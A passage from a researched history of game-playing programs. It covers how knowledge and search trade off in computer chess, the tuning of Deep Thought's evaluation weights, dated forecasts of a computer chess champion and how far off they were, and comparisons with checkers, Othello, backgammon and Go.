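0.60 + 0.40f = 0.70

so f is 25 percent. Now suppose that at greater depths the two figures are 80 and 83 percent. The same calculation gives 15 percent, so this later ply replaces less advice than the earlier one did. With noise, the program must ask more often. If the oracle is right only 90 percent of the time, the equation for the later ply becomes

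0.80(1 − f) + 0.90f = 0.83

and f rises to 30 percent.

Junghanns and Schaeffer reported that evidence from all three games supported their revised curve. But such a measure has a weakness if it uses random noise, because real evaluation functions make systematic mistakes. A program that misjudges trapped bishops will do so at every position in the search where one appears. Nau had already shown how much the effect of deeper search depends on whether neighbouring errors are independent.

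### What knowledge cost in practice

None of these experiments found that knowledge was useless. Phoenix gained hundreds of points from it, and HiTech improved without any extra speed. Yet most programmers of the period put their effort into speed, for practical reasons.

Tournament games are timed, and in the 1991 panel discussion Schaeffer said that no competitive chess program used the languages or knowledge representations developed by artificial intelligence researchers, because they were too slow. Robert Levinson, who chaired the panel, agreed that knowledge-based approaches had done badly because applying the knowledge took so much computing time. He added that most recent attempts had covered only a small part of chess, such as one kind of position, and so had largely avoided the problem of efficiency (Levinson and colleagues give about eight examples). Special hardware could apply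 knowledge quickly, as HiTech's did, but revising that knowledge could then take months of building and debugging.

Knowledge was also hard to test. Twenty rating points is a respectable gain for one rule, but distinguishing it from no gain with 95 percent confidence takes about 1,150 games. A 20-game match between versions of Phoenix took an average of 55 hours, so the test would have taken more than four months, and adding another rule might have changed the result. By contrast, a programmer who made the move generator 10 percent faster could confirm it in minutes. Schaeffer complained to the panel that nobody understood how search and knowledge interact, or the errors they introduce, and that nobody was building tools for defining chess knowledge.

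Feng-hsiung Hsu subtitled his talk on the same panel "'Expert inputs' are sometimes harmful". He blamed the failed revisions of Deep Thought's evaluation function on prejudices that capable players had put into the program along with their expertise. He still thought their advice was generally useful but didn't trust it completely, and he proposed an almost "knowledge-free" machine that would limit how much of it was used.

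"Knowledge-free" is a slightly misleading name, because such a machine would still hold plenty of chess knowledge. Experts would name the important features, such as isolated pawns. Statistics from good games would then determine how large the penalty for an isolated pawn should be, and whether it should be fixed or depend on other things.

### Fitting Deep Thought's weights

Hsu's team had already tried to tune the weights in Deep Thought's evaluation function, a weighted sum of about 100 features. Nobody could supply the true value of every position, so the team could not use the routine statistical method of choosing the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors. It relied instead on the winners' moves in 868 grandmaster games.

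Suppose a grandmaster accepts an isolated pawn and gets four more legal moves in return. With Shannon's weights the exchange is worth −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1, so the formula ranks the grandmaster's move below one that changes neither feature. Either the penalty for the pawn is too large or the bonus for mobility is too small. Deciding which takes more than one position, but it can be done with thousands that combine the features differently.

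Andreas Nowatzyk, a member of the team, wrote the program that did this in 1988. It worked roughly as follows:

1. Deep Thought searched 3 ply, plus captures, after every legal move in a position, and the program recorded the features of the position at the end of each best line.
2. If the evaluation preferred another move to the grandmaster's, the program raised the target value for the grandmaster's move by a small amount. It lowered the targets for the n other moves by 1/n of that amount each, so that values in general didn't drift upward.
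3. It left out moves that changed the evaluation by more than half a pawn, on the assumption that these involved tactics, which are the business of the search.
4. It calculated the weights that best fitted the new targets, and then repeated the whole process.

The early version of the fitting procedure made Deep Thought agree with grandmasters more often but did not make it play better, and the team concluded that these were different goals. As the fitting continued, the scores of good and bad moves moved closer together. This improved the agreement but made the program's play erratic, so the team had to add a correction that kept the scores apart. The best weights usually appeared after 10 to 15 rounds, although agreement with the grandmasters kept rising until round 20 or 30. This was overfitting, because the later rounds adjusted the weights to chance patterns in the 868 games. Some features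 came up so rarely in those games that the program could not set their weights reliably.

When the team let the program adjust whole tables of values, it gave a larger bonus for advancing a pawn near the centre of the board than for advancing one closer to the promotion squares. Murray Campbell, who had written the evaluation function, recognised established chess principles in the results that he had never programmed.

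According to the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Automated Tuning*, Jonathan Schaeffer and Paul Lu tried the method in 1990 on their checkers program, Chinook, but it produced no weights as good as those they had set by hand. Anantharaman, another member of the Deep Thought team, later returned to the problem with a software version of the program and a set of algorithms for maximising its agreement with master moves, the same goal that had proved misleading in the early version.

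Hsu's remedy also had little influence on Deep Blue. Campbell and colleagues report that people still set most of its weights by hand. Fitting a hundred weights had been difficult with 868 games, and Deep Blue had thousands of features. Later programs that learned nearly all of their evaluation from data, eventually with neural networks, needed far more games than grandmasters had ever played.

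## Dated forecasts of a computer champion and their errors

Many people who built, tested or played against chess programs predicted when one would beat the world champion. These forecasts are a good test of their reasoning because they committed to a date before knowing the result. Deep Blue's victory in May 1997 gives a date for measuring their errors, although they were not all predicting quite the same event.

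### Ten years from 1958

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell published the most famous forecast, also one of the least accurate, in 1958. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* quotes them as predicting that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". In an exchange of emails, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon (1998) trace the forecast to a 1957 meeting of operations researchers.

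Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast expired in 1968, when the best program played like an average tournament player. No machine beat the world champion for another 29 years. The rules kept computers from competing for the title, which hardly excuses the forecast because no machine of 1968 could have come close to winning it. Simon and Newell had cited recent developments and the speed of research. But according to Hsu and colleagues, nobody had programmed a machine to follow all the rules of chess until 1958, so Simon and Newell had no record of playing strength to extrapolate. In 1998 Simon called the forecast and three others published with it "a highly successful exercise in futurology", and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

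Chess players tended to err in the other direction. Winter, in *Chess and Computers*, quotes a 1963 book by Al Horowitz and Philip Rothenberg, who thought humans would probably keep the title for "centuries to come" unless someone built "a fantastic superspeed electronic brain", which later happened. Also in 1963, three Soviet grandmasters discussed the question on Moscow television. Vasily Smyslov thought a machine could no more outplay a man than a mechanical composer could rival human imagination. David Bronstein expected separate championships for people and machines by 2000. Yuri Averbakh thought a machine would be able to compete with masters and even grandmasters in about 35 years, but Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen after only 25.

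### Levy's bets

In August 1968 David Levy, then Scottish champion, beat John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), Levy offered to bet £500 that none would, and their host, the artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

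Levy recalled in an interview with Newborn (2006), *Oral History of David Levy*, that the sum was more than half his annual salary. Seymour Papert of MIT soon joined the bet. He was so confident that he wanted to bet on five years, but Levy thought that would be unfair to Papert and held him to ten. Another programmer's stake and a further £250 from Michie brought the total to £1,250.

Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, the leading program, 3½–1½ in Toronto. He made quiet moves whose purpose lay too far ahead for the program to calculate, and checked only that it had no short combination against him. He nearly lost the first game by overdoing this. In the fourth he tried sharp tactical play to see what would happen, and the program "just killed" him. He won a second bet, for $1,000 over five years, by easily beating Cray Blitz in 1984. By then he could see the programs catching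 up, so instead of betting again he helped to set up a prize for the first program to beat him. Deep Thought won it in December 1989 by 4–0, the score Levy had predicted. It had taken 21 years for a program to beat Levy in a match, rather than the ten McCarthy had forecast.

These bets were about beating an international master, who was several hundred rating points weaker than the world champion. In 1973 Levy wrote that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, but by 1979, in an interview reprinted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he was certain that there would be one. He expected computers to become 100,000 or a million times faster within about ten years and to wipe out the best players by sheer power. Chess machines sped up much less than that, though enough for Deep Thought to beat Levy. According to Rocks, in *‘Deep Thought’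 in chess*, leading programs of the late 1970s examined about 4,000 positions per second and Deep Thought examined 750,000, about 190 times as many.

### A straight line through the ratings

Levy later tried extrapolation. In *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (1986), he plotted programs' performance ratings against the year, drew the best-fitting straight line and extended it to the champion's level.

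Accounts differ on the year Levy's forecast gave. In a newsgroup discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, Phelps and Whitley (1993) report it as 1994, based on ratings for 1967 to 1985. Whitley took this from a 1991 book that Levy wrote with Monroe Newborn. In 2005 Levy told Newborn that the forecast had been for 1997 and was "spot on". The earlier account is probably more reliable, because Whitley wrote it four years before the match and could not have adjusted it to fit the result. If it is right, Levy's forecast was three years early, which is still good for a forecast made eight years ahead.

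However, small choices can move such a line a long way. Take just two points from the tournament record, Mac Hack's official rating of 1523 in 1967 and Belle's 2200 in 1983. The slope is

(2200 − 1523)/16 = 42 points per year

At that rate a program needs another 14 years to climb from 2200 to 2800, which gives 1997 exactly. But if the line starts from Mac Hack's best performance rating, 1820, the slope falls to 24 points per year and the date moves to 2008. If the champion's level is 2700 instead of 2800, the original line gives 1995. The rating scales also differ, since the programs had American ratings, which Levy put about 150 points above international ones. Subtracting 150 points from both programs' ratings moves the date to about 2001. Levy fitted his line to many more results, so it is less sensitive to any one of them, but he still had to choose a target rating and a rating scale.

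### Forty-three answers at Edmonton

At the 1989 world computer championship in Edmonton, 43 computer scientists and strong players named the year they expected a program to be able to beat the human champion. Phelps and Whitley give the average as 2005, leaving out anyone who answered "never", and the median as about 2000. A few very late dates made the average later than the median.

Whitley listed five of the forecasts for when a computer would beat the world champion. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who was building the machine that eventually did, said 1994. Larry Kaufman said 1995, Robert Hyatt said 2000, David Levy said 2014, and David Cahlander said it would never happen.

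Levy's answer is surprising because it was 20 years later than the date from his own graph. The graph's date was three years too early, and his answer was 17 years too late. He seems to have thought that programs still lacked something that speed would not supply. In his chapter in a 1990 book, *How Will Chess Programs Beat Kasparov?*, he recommended a kind of knowledge engineering that the editors, Tony Marsland and Jonathan Schaeffer, called promising but difficult.

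### From speed to a date

Deep Thought's victory over Larsen in November 1988 encouraged much shorter forecasts. Rocks reported in February 1989 that Hans Berliner expected Deep Thought's successor to be stronger than Kasparov within three years. A month later, Keene (1989), in *Computer slayer*, gave Berliner's figure as four years. COMPUTE!'s *DEEP THOUGHT* (1990) quoted a similar four-year forecast from Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery.

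Other forecasters showed their arithmetic, which usually had three steps: estimate the rating gap, divide by the gain per ply, and work out how much faster the machine must be. Herbert Simon and Jonathan Schaeffer did this in 1989 and expected a computer champion in a few years. Their sum can be reworked as follows:

1. The gap is 900 points. At 250 points per ply, close to Thompson's figure for Belle, the program needs 3.6 more plies, or about 4.
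2. If each ply takes eight times as much work, 4 plies require a machine 8⁴, or about 4,000, times as fast.
3. Now suppose that the gap runs from 1800 to 2700, and that a ply adds 250 points up to 2200 but only 100 above it. The program needs 400/250 + 500/100 = 6.6 plies, and a machine about 910,000 times as fast.

If speed doubles every 18 months, the smaller increase takes 18 years and the larger takes 30. A forecaster could therefore predict hardware progress perfectly and still be off by 12 years by choosing the wrong value for a ply.

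The actual increase was between the two. Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions per second in 1997, about 31,500 times the 4,000 of the late 1970s. (Levy said in 1979 that the top programs looked at up to two million positions per move. At three minutes per move, that would make the increase about 11,000 times.) If each extra ply requires eight times the speed, an increase of 31,500 times adds almost exactly 5 plies. Chess 4.7 was about 800 points below Kasparov's later level, so the gain was roughly 160 points per ply, though some of that came from better evaluation and search extensions.

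Two forecasts from around 1990 can be checked more closely because both started from Deep Thought. Hsu and colleagues planned a machine at least 1,000 times as fast, which would search more than a billion positions per second and play its first game in 1992. They extrapolated its rating to 3400, about 800 points above Deep Thought's at the time, and thought it might beat the champion that year. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so they were assuming about 80 points per doubling.

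In *Speculation*, Robinson (1995) estimates how strong a machine could be built within five years of 1990. The estimate allows a factor of 30 for faster chips and 250 for running about 1,000 of them together, which gives 3.75 billion positions per second. But it assumes a gain of only 40 rating points per doubling of speed above 2500, so the predicted rating is near 3000. Robinson also warns against the overconfidence that had led "top computer scientists to lose consecutive bets to David Levy".

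Both forecasts expected far too much speed. Even in 1997 Deep Blue's average was an eighth of what Hsu's team had planned and a thirtieth of Robinson's figure. To test the other half of the calculation, one can put in the speed that Deep Blue actually reached. It was 168 times as fast as Deep Thought, or 7.4 doublings. Starting from 2600, that gives:

| Assumed gain per doubling | Predicted rating for Deep Blue |
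|---|---|
| 80 points | 3190 |
| 40 points | 2900 |

Deep Blue's score against Kasparov corresponds to a rating of about 2860, with a 95 percent interval from 2640 to 3150. A gain of 40 points per doubling of speed fits well, while 80 looks too high even at the top of the interval. Deep Blue also had a much richer evaluation function than Deep Thought, which should have raised its rating above what speed alone would give. Hsu's team overestimated both the speed their machine would reach and the rating points each doubling would add. But they had allowed a margin of 500 points above Kasparov's best rating, which was large enough that Deep Blue still won, about five years late.

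### Arguing from known weaknesses

Others looked at programs' weaknesses and asked how long they would take to fix. In November 1981, mclure (1981) reported in *John McCarthy and computer chess* that, according to Ken Thompson, brute force might have hit a "brick wall" in playing strength. Thompson's machine reached master level two years later.

Schaeffer's published forecasts became more cautious as the machines improved. In 1990, in the foreword to the book that Thompson introduced, he and Marsland wrote that it might "still take a few years to defeat Kasparov" but that people would inevitably have to concede. A year later he told the panel chaired by Levinson that conventional methods would be inadequate "for a long time to come", since more speed alone would not fix programs' blind spots. Levinson and colleagues record that Marsland, on the same panel, based his forecast on faster and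 cheaper computers and expected the champion to lose an informal game within ten years and a 12-game match within 25.

The most detailed argument came from Hyatt, the chief programmer of Cray Blitz. In March 1993 Whitley asked the newsgroup whether Hyatt still stood by his forecast of 2000. Hyatt said he now thought 2010 to 2020 more likely. He had spent a couple of years puzzling over the isolated passed pawn, a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop but no friendly pawn can defend. Such a pawn sometimes wins the game and sometimes is lost. To tell which will happen, a player must judge how much effort each side will need to attack or defend it, and that usually lies well beyond the search. In a tournament two weeks earlier, Cray Blitz had created such a pawn, then tied up its pieces so badly defending it that it was lucky to draw. Hyatt also described a program that gave a bonus for a rook on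 the seventh rank and left the rook there too long, although it had no pawns to attack and was needed elsewhere.

He concluded that rules like these would let programs beat masters, but not Kasparov or Karpov if the champions could survive the tactics, which he believed they could. He thought programs already searched deeply enough and needed better knowledge. Deep Blue beat Kasparov four years later.

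The weaknesses were real, but the forecasts failed because a program loses games because of a weakness only if its opponent can reach a suitable position and then play it accurately. Hyatt himself had written that people often overreached while attacking a computer's many weaknesses and lost to a tactical blow. In the first game of his 1989 match with Deep Thought, Levy got a very good position with the methods that had worked in 1978. He told Newborn that he lost anyway because the program "could just see too much".

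Programmers could also repair particular faults faster than Hyatt expected. The Deep Blue team worked on evaluation between the two matches, and in the second game of the 1997 match the machine outplayed Kasparov in the kind of slow, strategic position that programs had always handled badly. Hyatt was therefore partly right that programs needed knowledge, but badly wrong about how long it would take to add. Levy made the same mistake in a forecast covering a much shorter period. He knew that grandmasters were helping IBM, but he had heard so many premature forecasts that he didn't think the team could improve the machine enough in 15 months.

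Kasparov was the most confident. In January 1988 he said there was "no way" a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, but Larsen lost to one ten months later. In 1989 Kasparov told an interviewer, in Winter's translation, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" By 1990 he accepted that a machine searching a billion positions per second might beat most grandmasters, adding "But not Karpov and me!" He argued that the best players could prepare for a machine's particular weaknesses, which he did successfully in 1996.

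### The errors side by side

This table lists the main forecasts of a computer beating the champion, with errors rounded to whole years. "Early" means the forecast date was before May 1997.

| Forecaster | Made | Main basis | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1958 | pace of early research | by 1968 | 29 years early |
| Levy | 1986 | line through ratings | 1994 | 3 years early |
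| Berliner | 1989 | not reported | by 1992 or 1993 | 4 to 5 years early |
| Edmonton, median | 1989 | individual opinions | about 2000 | 3 years late |
| Edmonton, mean | 1989 | individual opinions | 2005 | 8 years late |
| Hsu, at Edmonton | 1989 | not reported | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Levy, at Edmonton | 1989 | not reported | 2014 | 17 years late |
| Cahlander, at Edmonton | 1989 | not reported | never | wrong |
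| McCarthy (1989), in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* | 1989 | known methods, faster hardware | by 1999 | correct |
| Simon and Schaeffer | 1989 | speed needed to close the gap | a few years | took 8 years |
| Adams | 1990 | not reported | by 1994 | 3 years early |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | speed and rating | perhaps 1992 | 5 years early |
| Schaeffer | 1991 | known weaknesses | not for a long time | took 6 years |
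| Marsland | 1991 | faster, cheaper computers | by 2016 | correct, if 6 games count as 12 |
| Hyatt | 1993 | known weaknesses | 2010 to 2020 | 13 to 23 years late |

McCarthy's forecast was the most accurate. In June 1989 he thought it plausible that a computer using known techniques and expected advances in hardware would beat the champion "under normal match conditions" within ten years, and he added that it would probably use special chess hardware. He was right about both, although in 1978 he had lost money on another ten-year forecast.

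Forecasts that extended a measured trend gave dates a few years too early, while those that reasoned from weaknesses gave dates too late, and Hyatt's missed by much more. Measuring the error in years understates how far off some of the short forecasts were relative to the wait they predicted. Hsu's team expected to wait about two years and waited nearly seven. Levy's line implied a wait of eight years, and the actual wait was 11. Hyatt expected a wait of 17 to 27 years, and it took four.

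That is some evidence for extrapolation, but the forecasts are very few and not independent. Most of the trend forecasts drew on the same ratings and experiments, and everyone at Edmonton had just watched the same programs play. Whitley also chose which five answers to report, and may have picked the striking ones.

Simon and Newell also had no trend to extrapolate. For most of the period, scepticism was the better policy. Anyone who said each year that no computer would beat the champion in the next ten years would have been right every time from 1958 until early 1987, and then wrong every year until it happened. A long run of such correct forecasts is little evidence that the next one will be correct. Trusting in progress could fail too. Steven Edwards, a member of the newsgroup, won $50 by betting in 1985 that a program would reach a rating of 2400 before the end of 1990, but lost when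 he went double or nothing on one reaching the champion's level by the end of 1995.

### What counted as beating the champion

In the Edmonton question, "defeat" could mean winning one game or a match. When Whitley asked the newsgroup the question, Don Wedding answered 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in February 1996 and beat him in a match in 1997, so Wedding had the right year for the game but was 23 years late on the match. Paul Rubin thought a match would never happen, because no champion would agree to one once machines had begun to win games. Hyatt, who had been at Edmonton, said they had meant a match for the title, if one were possible.

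By that standard the event has never happened. Chabris points out in *Brave New Chess World* that Kasparov was still world champion after the 1997 match because the title was not at stake. Lee Daniel Crocker (1997) objected that Deep Blue would probably not have survived the qualifying rounds, since its builders had designed it to beat one man. Levy (1997) rated it more highly, placing it among the world's top four players with Kasparov, Karpov and Viswanathan Anand.

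Whitley suggested another reading, that the computer should be demonstrably superior to the champion. Few people think the 1997 match showed that. In 2005 Levy agreed with Newborn that Deep Blue had probably been slightly weaker than Kasparov. The match was level at 2½–2½ before the last game, which Kasparov lost after playing two well-known opening moves in the wrong order. If he had won that game, he would have won the match, and histories of computer chess would give a different date for the champion's defeat.

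The date of the first computer champion might have been several years later than 1997. Programs on commercially available computers drew three matches with top players in 2002 and 2003, and in 2006 one clearly beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik. Against 2006, the Edmonton average of 2005 is one year early, Levy's line is 12 years early, and his forecast of 2014 is only eight years late. Hyatt's range begins four years late instead of 13. Extrapolation's advantage over expert opinion therefore depends heavily on treating the close 1997 match as decisive.

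IBM's involvement has a similar effect. Schaeffer and Plaat write in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that the team spent seven years preparing for its return match with Kasparov. Few other organisations would have paid for hundreds of custom chips to play one opponent. Without IBM's project, the first victory would probably have had to wait for ordinary computers, so the project may have brought the date forward by up to nine years. Levy's line partly allowed for such projects, since the ratings it ran through included those of special machines such as Belle. Someone considering only ordinary programs had no particular reason to expect one.

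### Forecasts of what a win would mean

Some people also predicted what kind of program would win. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He expected a program that could do so to have general intelligence, and thought it might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

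Kasparov made a similar connection in 1989. He said no program would surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination, and asked whether anyone could picture a machine writing a novel or conducting the interview. Both men expected a chess machine to fail because of what they believed good chess requires. Deep Blue contradicted that belief as well as the forecast, because it could only play chess. Robert Levinson, in a 1997 article from UC Santa Cruz, said IBM had written "a terrific program to play chess, that's all".

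People who had watched brute force succeed were more careful. When McCarthy paid Levy in 1978, he wrote that he didn't mind losing. He had expected an intelligent program to win the bet for him, and was sorry that the real progress had come from unintelligent ones. In the 1979 interview Levy said that a champion that examined a few moves intelligently would be a significant advance in artificial intelligence, and that it would be a pity if brute force produced the champion instead. Hsu's team wrote in 1990 that the result would not reveal whether machines can think. They saw it as a contest between a single gifted player and the combined work of generations of mathematicians, scientists and engineers.

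Hofstadter changed his mind in 1996, after Deep Blue's first match with Kasparov. He told *The New York Times* that he had once believed chess required thought and now realised it did not. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said a machine could play well without deep thinking, much as an aircraft can fly without flapping its wings.

Schaeffer told the 1991 panel that the sooner a machine beat the champion the better, because researchers could then stop chasing speed and use chess to study the basic problems of artificial intelligence. Thompson had suggested in 1990 that Go might serve that purpose, because he thought chess had failed to.

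## Evidence from checkers, Othello, backgammon and Go

If the lesson from chess were general, faster full-width search should also have taken programs past the best players of other board games. In August 1997 a tournament organiser told Science News (1997) that computers were now ahead in several of the games at his event, whereas ten years earlier none had been close to championship level in any of them. However, the winning programs had used different methods, and Go programs were still very weak.

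### Checkers

Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher, began planning a checkers program in 1948 and spent three decades on it. He cared more about making it learn than about making it win, and he tried two learning methods. In rote learning, the program stored positions with the scores its searches had given them. If a later search ended at a stored position, the program used the stored score, which in effect let it look further ahead. In generalisation learning, it adjusted the weights in its evaluation function to bring its immediate score for a position closer to the score it got by looking ahead.

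Generalisation worked faster but soon reached a plateau, because the program could only weigh features from a list that people had written. It played the middle of the game surprisingly well and the opening and ending badly. In 1962 it beat a self-proclaimed master, and Schaeffer and Lake write in *Solving the Game of Checkers* that this single result led people to think the game was solved. Most researchers then moved on to chess.

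In 1989, Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began work on a checkers program called Chinook. Much like a chess program, it used alpha-beta search, a hand-tuned evaluation function and an opening book. It also had a database of the correct result for every position with seven or fewer pieces. In August 1992, Chinook played for the world title against Marion Tinsley, who had lost only five games since 1950. Chinook searched at least 19 ply on average, but Tinsley won four games to two, with 33 draws.

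*A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* (Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues, 1993) concluded that brute force alone would not defeat human champions in games as complex as checkers. It argued that extra search eventually stops being worthwhile, that Chinook was close to that point, and that programmers would have to solve the same problem before computers could dominate chess. The paper described its evidence as anecdotal, and Chinook's match against Tinsley was not a clean test of search depth, because three of the program's four losses came from mistakes in the opening and the fourth was a forfeit. But Tinsley could correctly analyse some positions whose solution lay more than 60 ply ahead, deeper than Chinook could have searched with any likely increase in speed.

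For the 1994 rematch the team had a computer with about ten times the raw power, which added at least two ply. Much of their other work went into knowledge. They found that one tactic, giving up one piece to capture two, caused about half of the evaluation function's serious errors. Writing rules to recognise it was hopeless because they had to account for 28 of the board's 32 squares. So the team had the computer search eight million simplified positions in advance and store one bit for each, recording whether the tactic worked. This table and a few simpler patterns removed about three-quarters of the serious errors. It's hard to say which side of the dispute deserves the credit, since the table was chess-style knowledge about tactics but a search had produced it.

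Tinsley drew the first six games of the rematch and then withdrew because he was ill, so Chinook took the title without beating him in a match. In 1994 and 1995 Chinook lost one of 196 games, compared with seven of 99 in 1992. By then it had a faster machine, bigger databases, a much better opening book and fewer bugs, so the claim that brute force alone was enough was never properly tested in checkers. It wasn't in chess either, because Deep Blue's builders spent their last year mostly on evaluation.

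The later work on checkers favours search more clearly. In 2007 Schaeffer's team proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They worked backward from the end of the game to build a database of all positions with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion of them, and searched forward from the start until the lines of play reached positions in the database. Schaeffer writes in *One Jump Ahead* (2008) that the work took eighteen years. The team had earlier tried to replace the databases with neural networks and genetic algorithms, but the error rates were too high.

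### Othello

Othello players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and turn over enemy discs they trap in a line. The player with more discs at the end wins. In August 1997, three months after Deep Blue's match, the program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, six games to none. It ran on an ordinary PC and searched 160,000 positions per second, the same speed as Belle.

Logistello's advantage was its evaluation function, which Michael Buro fitted to data and described in *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* (2000). The function uses 46 groups of squares, such as a three-by-three corner or a diagonal. Each square is black, white or empty, so a nine-square corner has 3^9 = 19,683 possible arrangements, and a table holds a value for each. The program adds the 46 values for the current position, plus a small term for who is likely to move last. It has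 separate tables for 13 stages of the game.

That made about 1.2 million weights, far too many to set by hand. Buro chose the ones that minimised the total squared error

E = sum over all positions of (r − e)²

where r is the value of a training position and e is the evaluation function's estimate. Unlike Deep Thought's team, Buro had values to fit to: several million Othello positions from self-play, labelled with their true minimax values or an approximation.

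Compared with his previous method, the fitted weights added about as much strength as two more ply of full-width search or a machine ten times as fast. The gap to older programs was much larger. In test games, Bill, a leading program of the late 1980s, searched 8 to 9 ply and was only about as strong as Logistello searching 3 ply.

Logistello's search was selective too. Its method, ProbCut, uses a shallow search to predict the result of a deep one, and skips the deep search if a useful result looks unlikely. Buro reports that this made the program considerably stronger than it was with full-width alpha-beta. Othello therefore favours knowledge over raw speed, but few people in the chess dispute had argued for this kind of knowledge, in which a person chose the groups of squares and the computer calculated the values of more than a million arrangements.

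### Why depth stopped helping

Andreas Junghanns of the Alberta group wrote in a newsgroup thread started by Jouni Uski that the group had found clear diminishing returns from deeper search in both checkers and Othello. Chess experiments at the time were inconclusive. In *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies*, DeCoste wrote that returns fell off at around 10 ply in chess and at shallower depths in checkers.

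Junghanns proposed that the worse a program's knowledge, the more it gains from search and the later those gains begin to shrink. On this view, chess programs kept improving with deeper search partly because they evaluated positions badly.

But the increase in draws that explains much of Fritz 6's decline is also a reason to expect a flat curve in checkers. Checkers is a draw with correct play, and strong players seldom lose. Chinook's 1995 title match against Don Lafferty had one win and 31 draws. Chinook's endgame databases add to the effect, since its searches could reach them within a few moves of the start of the game. Searching deeper then leaves fewer moves on which the program can go wrong.

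Diminishing returns from deeper search are poor evidence that search will fall short of human play. When the checkers program Chinook retired in 1997, it was rated about 200 points above the best human player, although its developers said it had by then gained nearly all it could from searching deeper.

### Backgammon

Backgammon players roll two dice before each move, which gives 21 different rolls with roughly 20 ways to play each. Without cut-offs, every extra ply therefore multiplies the work by about 420, and a three-ply search has about 74 million end positions. Alpha-beta helps much less than it does in chess, because a move that turns out badly after one roll may still be best on average.

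Hans Berliner wrote the first strong backgammon program, BKG 9.8, which beat the new world champion, Luigi Villa, by seven points to one in 1979. The match lasted only five games, and the program was lucky with the dice. Berliner analyzed the match and found that the program had missed the best play in eight of the 73 positions where it had a choice, while Villa had played correctly almost every time.

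Gerald Tesauro of IBM got much further with learning. His first program, Neurogammon, learned from the games of expert players. His next, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself. It used a neural network that took in a position and estimated how many points the player could expect to win. After each move it corrected the previous estimate a little in the direction of the new one:

new value = old value + α × (next estimate − old value)

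Suppose the network's estimate of its expected winnings is 0.2 points, and one move later it is 0.5. If α is 0.1, the estimate for the first position rises to 0.23. At the end of the game the actual result replaces the next estimate, and over many games its effect spreads back to earlier positions. In practice the program changes the network's weights, which also changes its estimates for similar positions. Samuel had used much the same idea, but his program could only reweight a short list of features, while a network can form combinations that nobody has listed.

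In the 1993 symposium volume where the Chinook team reconsidered brute force, Tesauro announced in the title of his paper that TD-Gammon had reached master level (AAAI 1993, contents list). Version 3.0 had about 50,000 weights and had trained on nearly 1.5 million games. In 1998 it lost to the world champion, Malcolm Davis, by only eight points over 100 games. Later analyses by Davis and Tesauro suggested that, apart from one terrible doubling decision, the program may have played better than any human.

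Backgammon is the clearest case of knowledge beating search. It gives only weak support to writing that knowledge by hand, because TD-Gammon learned most of what it knew, though Tesauro added expert features and a small selective search to later versions. TD-Gammon also needed a great deal of computation, most of it for training rather than during play.

Learning did not carry over easily to checkers. Chinook's developers tried Deep Thought's method, then neural networks and genetic algorithms, but none improved on the weights they had set by hand.

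### Go before 2006

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture enemy stones. Susan Epstein, a computer scientist at Hunter College, gives the average number of legal moves as 250, compared with 35 in chess. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) used a figure of 200 and calculated that a machine as fast as Deep Blue, even with good pruning, would take a year and a half per move to look 14 ply ahead.

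The number of moves in Go was only part of the difficulty. With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta cuts the effective number of moves per position from 250 to about 16, so an extra ply takes four doublings of speed, compared with 2.6 in chess. That makes progress slower but not hopeless. The worse problem was that nobody had a fast evaluation function, and searching 14 ply is no use if the program can't judge the positions it reaches. In chess, counting material alone gives a rough estimate of who is winning. In Go all the stones are alike, and counting territory is a poor guide, because one stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies.

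Programmers therefore relied on knowledge. David Fotland's The Many Faces of Go had about 1,100 patterns and about 200 strategic ideas, and considered only 5 to 10 moves in each position. Fotland told the newspaper that brute-force searching was "completely and utterly worthless for Go". His knowledge-based program also did poorly. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* discusses a game from August 1998 that the program lost despite a head start of 29 stones, when a normal handicap is nine at most.

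Search worked well in small parts of Go. In *Search Versus Knowledge for Solving Life and Death Problems in Go*, Kishimoto and Müller (2005) described a search engine that decides whether an enclosed group of stones can survive. It outperformed GoTools, which had been the best program for such problems for 15 years, even though people had thought that solving them required large amounts of hand-written knowledge. An enclosed problem has few legal moves, and the group either lives or dies, so the search avoids the two usual obstacles in Go, which are the number of possible moves and the difficulty of evaluating positions.

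### Forecasts about Go

Many researchers expected Go to require the human-like program that chess had failed to produce. Levinson and colleagues record that David Wilkins, who wrote PARADISE, recommended Go to the 1991 panel for this reason. He said that a successful symbolic Go program would have to plan and use goal-directed search, and would encourage machine learning and visual reasoning. Fotland said in the New York Times article *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (2002) that writing a strong Go program would teach people more about making computers think like humans than chess had.

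Most predictions of when computers would beat humans were far too late. In the 1997 article, the astrophysicist Piet Hut thought it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer", but it took 19. His reason was that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months. This was a fair description of the programs but weak evidence of how fast they would improve. Hyatt had made the same mistake about chess.

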